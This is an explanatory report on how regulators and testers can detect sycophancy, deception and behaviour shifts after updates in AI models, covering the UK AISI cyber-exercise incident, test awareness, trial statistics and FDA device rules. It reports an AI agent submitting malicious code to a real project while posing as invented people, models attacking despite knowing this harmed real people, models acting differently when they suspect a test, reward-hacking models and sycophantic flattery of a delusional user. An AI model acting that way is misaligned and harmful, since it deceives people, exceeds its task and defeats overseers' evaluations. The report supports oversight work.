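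The newest model in that study dates from January 2025. The 2026 budget experiment by So and Imas came closer to showing concealment, because the reasons stated in the memo differed from the model's notes, but one example can't show how often this happens.

Tests of current models outside finance have produced mixed results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. A few months later, UK AISI accidentally found much worse behavior.

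### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

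On July 28, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5's actions occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

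General network security caught the behavior because the institute had no monitor designed to watch that exercise live. Once staff looked at the action log, they could easily prove part of the deception. A single agent had created the accounts and posed as several people.

It was harder to establish whether Mythos 5 had recognized that its target was real. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, it was still trying to trick someone, but it was mistaken rather than lying when it said the person was simulated.

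For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used evidence that few outsiders could get. They had unredacted transcripts and the models' full written reasoning, while other testers may see only a summary. They could also run the models with the cyber filters off, and they shared findings with Anthropic as they worked. They did not have detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

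The researchers' main method was to replay the episode from an edited summary. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 225 continuations per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

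With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK." Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

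These replays make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the facts. They do not prove that it concealed what it knew, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. A model can answer correctly when questioned and fail to apply the same information during a task. The researchers suggest that training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

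The researchers think the most likely explanation is a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on.

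This failure is harder for an examiner to detect than the trading agent's. Comparing the agent's notes with its report exposes a false report when the notes are accurate. If the notes contain the same convenient falsehood, the comparison finds no discrepancy. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's earlier incidents.

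The researchers next tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The researchers had evidence only from cybersecurity, so the rates are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a bank or clinic. Their evidence for the cause was indirect, because they could not study the models' training. The institute's setup also contributed to the original incident. Faulty instructions made some exercises look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were adequate. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested.

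### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. A model that can tell may behave differently than it would in real use, much as a restaurant might clean its kitchen for an inspector. Some of the clues are hard to remove, such as an unusually convenient temptation to misbehave, or simulated software that does not respond quite as the real software would.

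Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has published examples of models reasoning in writing about hidden tests and about whether someone is watching. In one example, the model decides to obey a rule after noting that a violation would be visible. An examiner who saw only the obedient answer would learn little about what the model does when unobserved.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that can bias a test in opposite directions. A model may misbehave more than usual if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody can get hurt, but less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

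In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output included a statement that its software tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. The statement was correct, which makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. The attacks were still outside the limits of its assigned task.

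Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when asked afterward. The later Anthropic models mentioned a possible test much more often and attacked much less. AISI's researchers therefore could not say with confidence whether those models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

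These measurements depend mostly on what the models write. If a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, as in Google's training run, it can presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the true rates of test awareness may be higher.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. So a deployer can't excuse bad behavior merely because the model wrote that it was in a simulation. AISI's researchers recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of alignment, particularly if the model often recognizes tests.

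### How many clean trials are enough?

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes between testing whether a model can do something and testing whether it will actually misbehave. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but determining whether it will misbehave can take a very large number of trials if the failure is rare.

Suppose a model deceives in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no deception in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

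(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a tester sees no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

A rate that low can still matter. If a bank's assistant has a million conversations a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 deceptive conversations a month. But if a person needs ten minutes to review each trial, reviewing 30,000 trials takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Testers can have another AI model review the trials, as AISI did, but a reviewer that misses half of the deceptions doubles the number of trials needed.

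AISI's results for the two best-behaved models it tested show why a clean record should be read cautiously. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 made none in 500. The rule of three gives upper limits of about 1% and 0.6% on their attempt rates. But both sets of runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, and a model is likely to behave similarly each time it meets the same one. If the repeats add no information, each model has effectively had only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3% for both. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not the harm or the limits of the task, so it might attempt attacks more often where they are easier.

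The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which fails when the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and never deceives when it does. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its deception rate in real use rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The bank could have up to 1,000 deceptive conversations a month instead of 100. If the model recognizes every trial, the trials set no limit on deception in real use, however many the examiner runs. The examiner usually doesn't know which of these cases applies, because nobody can reliably measure whether a model knows it is being tested.

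A random sample of real conversations avoids much of this problem, since there is no staged test for the model to recognize. The 3/*n* rule works here too, as long as the examiner can identify deception. But the examiner no longer controls what information the model has, and needs the deployer's logs to find out. A regulator may not have the power to demand those logs.

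## How would anyone notice that an update changed a model's behavior?

An update can outdate earlier test results for sycophancy or deception, yet the product usually keeps its name. Outsiders may learn of a change from an announcement or from users' complaints. They can also find it by comparing test results from before and after the update, but only if someone tested the earlier version.

### What can change under one name

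A bank's assistant could keep the same name and logo for two years while every part in this table changed.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Further training makes the model more agreeable |
| System prompt | Developer and deployer | The bank adds an instruction to sound encouraging |
| Safety filters | Developer and deployer | A filter starts blocking questions about debt |
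| Routing between models | Developer or deployer | Simple questions go to a cheaper model |
| Retrieval sources and tools | Mostly the deployer | The assistant starts reading a new set of product brochures |
| Settings | Developer and deployer | The bank shortens the model's reasoning to save money |
| Servers and their software | Developer or cloud company | A compressed copy of the model replaces the full one |

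A model's behavior can change without its developer intending it. According to company statements cited in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025, twice because of rogue employees and once because of a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

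### What developers announce and what a fixed version guarantees

Developers announce when they release a model and when they will retire it. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models and features by date. OpenAI also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in its *Model deprecations*. Smaller changes are harder to follow. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that companies that serve models usually don't document their default system prompts, their serving software or the settings that control randomness.

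Deployers can partly protect themselves from updates by choosing a fixed version of a model. They usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to it. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one fixed version, while gpt-5-chat-latest refers to whatever version ChatGPT is using at the time. A fixed version should keep the same weights, but deployers can't easily check that it does, and their own prompt, documents or tools can still change.

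Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a cheap way for outsiders to check for changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, but none at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Almost all of these affected open-weight models served by other companies, though one affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Two companies replied to the researchers' questions, but both declined to give details.

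The 2026 follow-up needs only the model's text. It uses prompts on which two different first words are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year, which even a small medical board could afford. But the method works best with randomness set to its minimum, and Anthropic's newer models no longer accept that setting. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the style of two samples of a model's writing. All these methods can show that something changed, but not whether the model became more sycophantic or someone merely replaced a server.

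A fixed version also has an end date. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 in its API on December 11, 2026, and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired it on November 30. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so every deployer still using it has to switch to another model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to make comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights, but an outside investigator can't run them without the company's help. If a patient complained in October about something Sonnet 4.5 wrote in August, a medical board would have had only a few weeks to test the version involved.

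### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusually well documented because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that training pushes the model to raise. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

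The update mostly did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect with a model that flattered them. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later said that this decision was wrong.

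OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce it. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's replies. Georgetown Law describes one user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth.

| Date in 2025 | What happened at OpenAI | What an outside regulator could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Test scores look good, but some expert testers have doubts | Nothing |
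| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout begins | Different answers on some accounts, if it had earlier answers to compare |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes | The same difference on all accounts |
| April 26–27 | Staff monitor usage and feedback, see the problem by Sunday, and change the system prompt that night | Users' complaints and screenshots, then another unexplained shift in the answers |
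| Monday, April 28 | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours | Possibly a mixture of old and new behavior |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The first account appears | Official confirmation, when the faulty version is gone or nearly gone |
| Friday, May 2 | The second account appears | The testers' doubts and the lack of a sycophancy test |

OpenAI finished rolling back the update about five days after the rollout began. That is fast, but a regulator that waited for official confirmation would have been too late to examine the faulty version. To catch the change on the first or second day, the regulator would have had to ask ChatGPT the same questions every day. Testing a dated version of GPT-4o through the API would probably not have revealed the change, because OpenAI had made it to the model in ChatGPT.

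An outsider would have found it even harder to trace the cause. OpenAI offered only an early assessment that blamed a combination of changes, and one of its model designers said the system prompt had also had unintended effects. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. OpenAI did promise to test for sycophancy before release, to let behavioral problems block a launch even when metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

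People noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was so obvious. Screenshots from users would not have revealed a subtler change, such as a rise in harmful agreement from 5% to 8%.

### Changed habits and lost abilities

Smaller shifts show up only when someone compares versions systematically. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-discussed attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

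Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can change its behavior without losing an ability. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, though worse at following the instruction to supply only code.

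The prime-number test had a different flaw. At first it contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The 84% and 51% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which a model that always answers "composite" gets about half right. The March version still did well on it, perhaps because many of the new composites had easy factors such as 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such numbers from their test.

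The critics were right that the study didn't show a general decline. But as they also pointed out, a change in behavior can still break a product. A deployer whose software expected plain code would have had to fix the software whether or not the model had become less capable. Averages can also hide changes that matter. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%, but 12% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

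A more recent comparison concerns behavior closer to sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and scored how far ChatGPT encouraged them. It compared results from October 2025 with those of an earlier project that used the same 14 opening messages in August. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in the model offered as gpt-5-chat-latest. By October, the ratio for the model under that name had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in method is less likely to explain the reversal.

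Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and according to OpenAI's documentation, this model name refers to whatever version ChatGPT is using. Safety tests can still be useful for products built on a fixed version, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the tests are practically worthless because a product can change the next day. Their other main finding is that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on ChatGPT's website, although OpenAI offers that API version for studying the website's behavior. A regulator therefore has to test the product that people use.

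Changing a setting can also expose a shift that earlier tests missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and human oversight looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests an assistant with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, may release behavior it has never tested. Kaplan produced the shift deliberately in small models, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary update causes one.

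### How a regression test works

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the company that makes the clinic's assistant has 60 days to replace a model that is about to retire. It could proceed like this:

1. The company lists the behaviors it cares about and writes prompts for each. For harmful agreement, it pairs medical questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, as in the sycophancy tests described earlier.
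2. Before it sees any results, it decides how large a change would matter and how many prompts it needs to detect one.
3. It runs the prompts through the old version twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study, GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself on 3% to 7% of opinion questions, while its March and June versions disagreed on 27%.
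4. It runs the same prompts through the new version, with the same system prompt, documents and settings. If it also wants to rewrite the system prompt, it tests that separately, so that it can tell which change had which effect.
5. One grader scores all the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the grader is an AI model, the company keeps that model fixed too. Kaplan points out that a grader's steady biases mostly cancel out in a comparison, although a change that falls entirely within its blind spots will still go unnoticed.
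6. The company compares each behavior separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behavior didn't move, even though two of them had clearly shifted.
7. It repeats any worrying result with new prompts, then decides whether to switch, adjust the system prompt or look for another model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test a replacement model before switching. A regulator could run the same test or ask for the deployer's results, but the comparison needs either a working copy of the old version or a good record of its answers.

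### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the clinic's old model agrees with a harmful suggestion in 5% of test conversations, and the company wants to know whether the new one has raised this to 8%. The usual approximation for the number of independent prompts per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The terms 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.08 × 0.92 measure how much the two results vary by chance. With 1,055 prompts per version, the tester would expect about 53 harmful agreements from the old version and 84 from the new one. With only 200 prompts per version, the test would miss the rise about three times in four.

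Rarer failures take far larger tests to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 prompts per version, so a regression test of ordinary size provides little evidence about rare deception.

The prompts also have to be independent, so ten wordings of one question don't count as ten prompts. Kaplan wrote six wordings of most questions but counted each question only once in the statistics. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts and comparing their answers question by question can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some questions are hard for both.

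Another problem is that testing many behaviors makes false alarms likely. If the company checks 50 behaviors at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 92%. A regulator that demanded an explanation for every alarm would spend much of its time on chance results, and a deployer could dismiss a real problem as a false alarm.

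The company could test each behavior at a stricter significance level of 0.1%, which cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 5% but raises the number of prompts needed from 1,055 to about 2,300. It could instead repeat each flagged test at the 5% level with new prompts. On average, only 0.125 false alarms would remain after both rounds, but the chance of catching a real rise from 5% to 8% would fall from 80% to 64%. For a serious harm such as a wrong drug dose, accepting more false alarms may be better.

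### Why public tests lose value

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. To avoid this, Chen, Zaharia and Zou wrote a new programming test from recent problems. Contamination especially affects comparisons between versions, because the newer model has had more opportunity to learn the test and may score better even if its behavior with real customers has not improved.

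*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, published its opening prompts in May 2026 and later tested four models released that September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can't easily rule out that any of the four trained on those prompts, though the timing doesn't prove it. The two sycophancy datasets that Georgetown Law recommended in 2025 are also freely available online.

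A developer can also train a model to do well on a familiar type of question without copying any particular test. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat while training on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Because of extra safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

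A regulator could keep its prompts private and replace some for each test, while reusing the rest to compare versions. Deployers and the public would then have to trust a test they could not inspect, so the regulator might publish prompts as it retires them. Even private prompts don't stay entirely secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to the developer's servers.

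## Can the FDA's device rules catch a change in a model's behavior?

Of the regulators in finance, medicine and law, only the FDA routinely requires companies to ask permission before changing a product. This works when the manufacturer makes the change itself. But a device built on a general-purpose model can also change when the model's developer releases an update, and the manufacturer may not know it has anything to file.

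### How a software device gets cleared

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, go on sale without a review. Most Class II devices need a 510(k) clearance. To get one, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new safety questions. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, which needs no predicate. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

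After an 85-day review, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin app, through a 510(k) as equivalent to an older dose calculator, d-Nav (FDA, 2025). A doctor sets up a treatment plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The patient reports blood sugar readings by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app works out the next dose from the plan. The company submitted tests of the software, its cybersecurity and its ease of use, but ran no clinical trial.

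The FDA told UpDoc in its letter that the company must file a new submission for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first judges whether a change meets this standard. Whatever it decides, it must review, approve and document the change in its own files, which FDA inspectors can read. A company that should have filed and didn't is selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which is illegal. The manufacturer can carry out these duties only if someone there knows that something has changed.

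### Permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes when it first files. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the expected changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without filing again, as long as it follows the plan.

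UpDoc's plan covers new default settings, additional insulin products and dosing features, redesigned screens, and new ways to enter data. It does not cover replacing a language model. Every change must pass all of its automated tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged. A 100% pass rate is a sensible standard for arithmetic, but it would be hard to apply to a language model, whose answers vary.

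Suppose the FDA has cleared a different app, which texts with patients after knee replacements. It asks about symptoms and tells them whether to wait, call the surgeon or go to the emergency room. The app runs on a general-purpose model, and its PCCP lets the manufacturer switch to a newer version of the model once that version has passed 1,000 test conversations.

One night the model's developer releases an update that makes the model warmer. The manufacturer had set the app to use the newest version, so the app changes too. The next morning a patient writes that her calf is sore and swollen, but it's probably just the exercises. The old version told such patients to call the surgeon at once, because a swollen calf after a knee replacement can mean a blood clot. The new version agrees that exercise often causes soreness and suggests rest.

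The PCCP does not cover this change, because it covers only changes that are tested first and nobody tested the new version. The manufacturer would then have to ask whether the update could significantly affect safety. It plainly could, so the manufacturer should go back to the old version or seek a new clearance. But it will do this only after it learns of the update, perhaps from a surgeon whose patient arrived in hospital with a clot. Until then, neither the manufacturer nor the FDA knows that the device being sold differs from the one the FDA cleared.

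A more careful manufacturer would have chosen a fixed version of the model. When the developer announced that version's retirement, the manufacturer could have run the 1,000 conversations on the replacement. Those conversations would catch the new behavior only if some of the simulated patients suggested a harmless cause for their symptoms, since both versions might respond correctly to a plain report of a swollen calf. The FDA would at least have had a chance to notice this gap when it reviewed the plan.

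If the PCCP did not list a change of model, the model's provider could retire the old model before the FDA finished reviewing the switch to a new one. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and 60 days is less time than the FDA took to review UpDoc. OpenAI usually gives six months, which leaves more time for a review.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative device?

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorized a device that uses generative AI. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced its app in June 2026 as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to include language models that talk with patients. In September, a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative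 AI-enabled devices.

The FDA's records support a narrow reading of the UpDoc clearance. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists the product as a drug dose calculator, and its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model. The summary describes a "Conversation Service" that deals with the patient and a separate "Clinical Service," and it requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* compares these records with a patent, which describes a language model that conducts the conversation and a clinical algorithm that sets the dose.

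The FDA has cleared UpDoc's device, which the company says contains language models, but according to the government it has not authorized any device as a generative one. Both can be true because in 2024 the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which a generative model is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's patients can enter their readings by hand, so one could argue that the chat is not integral, although the company names the chat as a key difference from d-Nav.

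Fixed dosing rules only partly protect patients from a sycophantic model. If a patient mentions feeling shaky but blames coffee, a model that accepts this explanation might record no symptom of low blood sugar. The calculator would then apply the dosing rules correctly to wrong information. The FDA's public summary doesn't describe a test for this, though the company's full submission may include one.

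Other generative products have come before the FDA without receiving clearance. The agency has given tools that draft radiology reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sales. MedTech Dive also describes a pilot program that exempts some companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

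### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not even draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency deliberately left open whether it has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the premarket ideas fit existing processes but that the postmarket ones may need new authority. The postmarket ideas are the ones that would help most with updates. Covington says formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA first published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

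The FDA's discussion paper starts with a grid for rating risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care rates high, even though the software only supplies information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating. The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier devices.

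A device's place on the grid depends partly on the model's behavior, so a model update can move the device. A chat that starts with general information can turn into instructions, and a more agreeable model may give instructions to any patient who asks twice. For this reason, the FDA would judge devices on realistic conversations.

Before clearance, the manufacturer would test the finished device, with its own prompts and filters, on up to ten elements. The table describes them and adds a judgment, not from the FDA's paper, about whether each could reveal sycophancy or deception.

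| Element | What testers would look for | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Over-reassurance; escalating too late, too little or too often | Likely, with paired cases | Unlikely |
| Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation; drifting off task over many turns | Partly | Unlikely |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts | Partly | Bluffing only |
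| Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines and drug interactions | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Gathering information | Missing questions; settling on a diagnosis too early | Partly | Unlikely |
| Calculation | Wrong doses; accepting implausible values | Partly | Unlikely |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging overreliance | Partly | Unlikely |
| Reliability | Different answers after rewording, repetition or a long conversation | Likely, if patients apply pressure | Unlikely |
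| Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or literacy levels | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Acting through other software | Missed tool errors; irreversible steps without a human check | Unlikely | Possible, with action logs |

Any of the ten could reveal an update shift, but only if someone repeats the test after the update and compares the results.

### Over-reassurance and long conversations

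The test for over-reassurance comes closest to a test for sycophancy. A tester could give the knee app 200 cases of a swollen calf and count how often it fails to send the patient to the surgeon. The count would show whether the app is dangerous, but not whether it is sycophantic.

To measure sycophancy, the tester needs two versions of each case, one with the patient's guess that exercise is to blame and one without it. Suppose the app misses 6 of the 200 cases without the guess and 30 with it. The failure rate rises from 3% to 15%, and that 12-point difference is sycophancy. A benchmark that left out the guess would show only the 3% failure rate and miss the larger problem.

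The FDA would also count unnecessary trips to the emergency room as a harm. Otherwise, an app could get a perfect score by sending everyone there. Counting these trips also matters because sycophancy can make an app overstate urgency as well as understate it. A frightened patient may lead the app to call an ordinary ache an emergency.

Testing for over-reassurance would not be enough for a tool that advises doctors. The clinic's assistant that abandoned a correct dose recommendation when a doctor objected might still pass the FDA's dosing element, which covers calculations by weight and kidney function, because such a test need not include a doctor who objects. The list covers automation bias, in which a person relies too heavily on the device, but it has no equally explicit test for a device that defers too readily to a doctor.

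Long conversations fall under the reliability element. A tester can put the same facts into one message or spread them over 20 turns, then compare the advice. The knee app is harder to test because it texts with patients for six weeks. By the end, its stored history might include a dozen remarks from the patient about hating hospitals. Such background can sway a model more than open disagreement, as in Zhao and colleagues' finance experiments. Even a long test could therefore miss the worst failures if it starts with an empty history.

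### Would any of this expose deception?

None of the ten elements directly tests for deception. The test for false confidence can catch a device that gives a firm answer where guidelines conflict, but it can't show that the device was acting on contrary information.

The element for devices that act through other software could detect more. Suppose the knee app can send messages to the surgeon's office. A tester could block a message so that the app receives an error, then read what the app tells the patient. If the app says the surgeon has her report, the tester has the false statement and a log showing that the message failed. The tester could easily repeat this 100 times. But the FDA describes the skill as recognizing tool errors, so a grader might check only whether the app tried again. The agency could fix this by asking graders to compare what the app told the patient with the action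 log.

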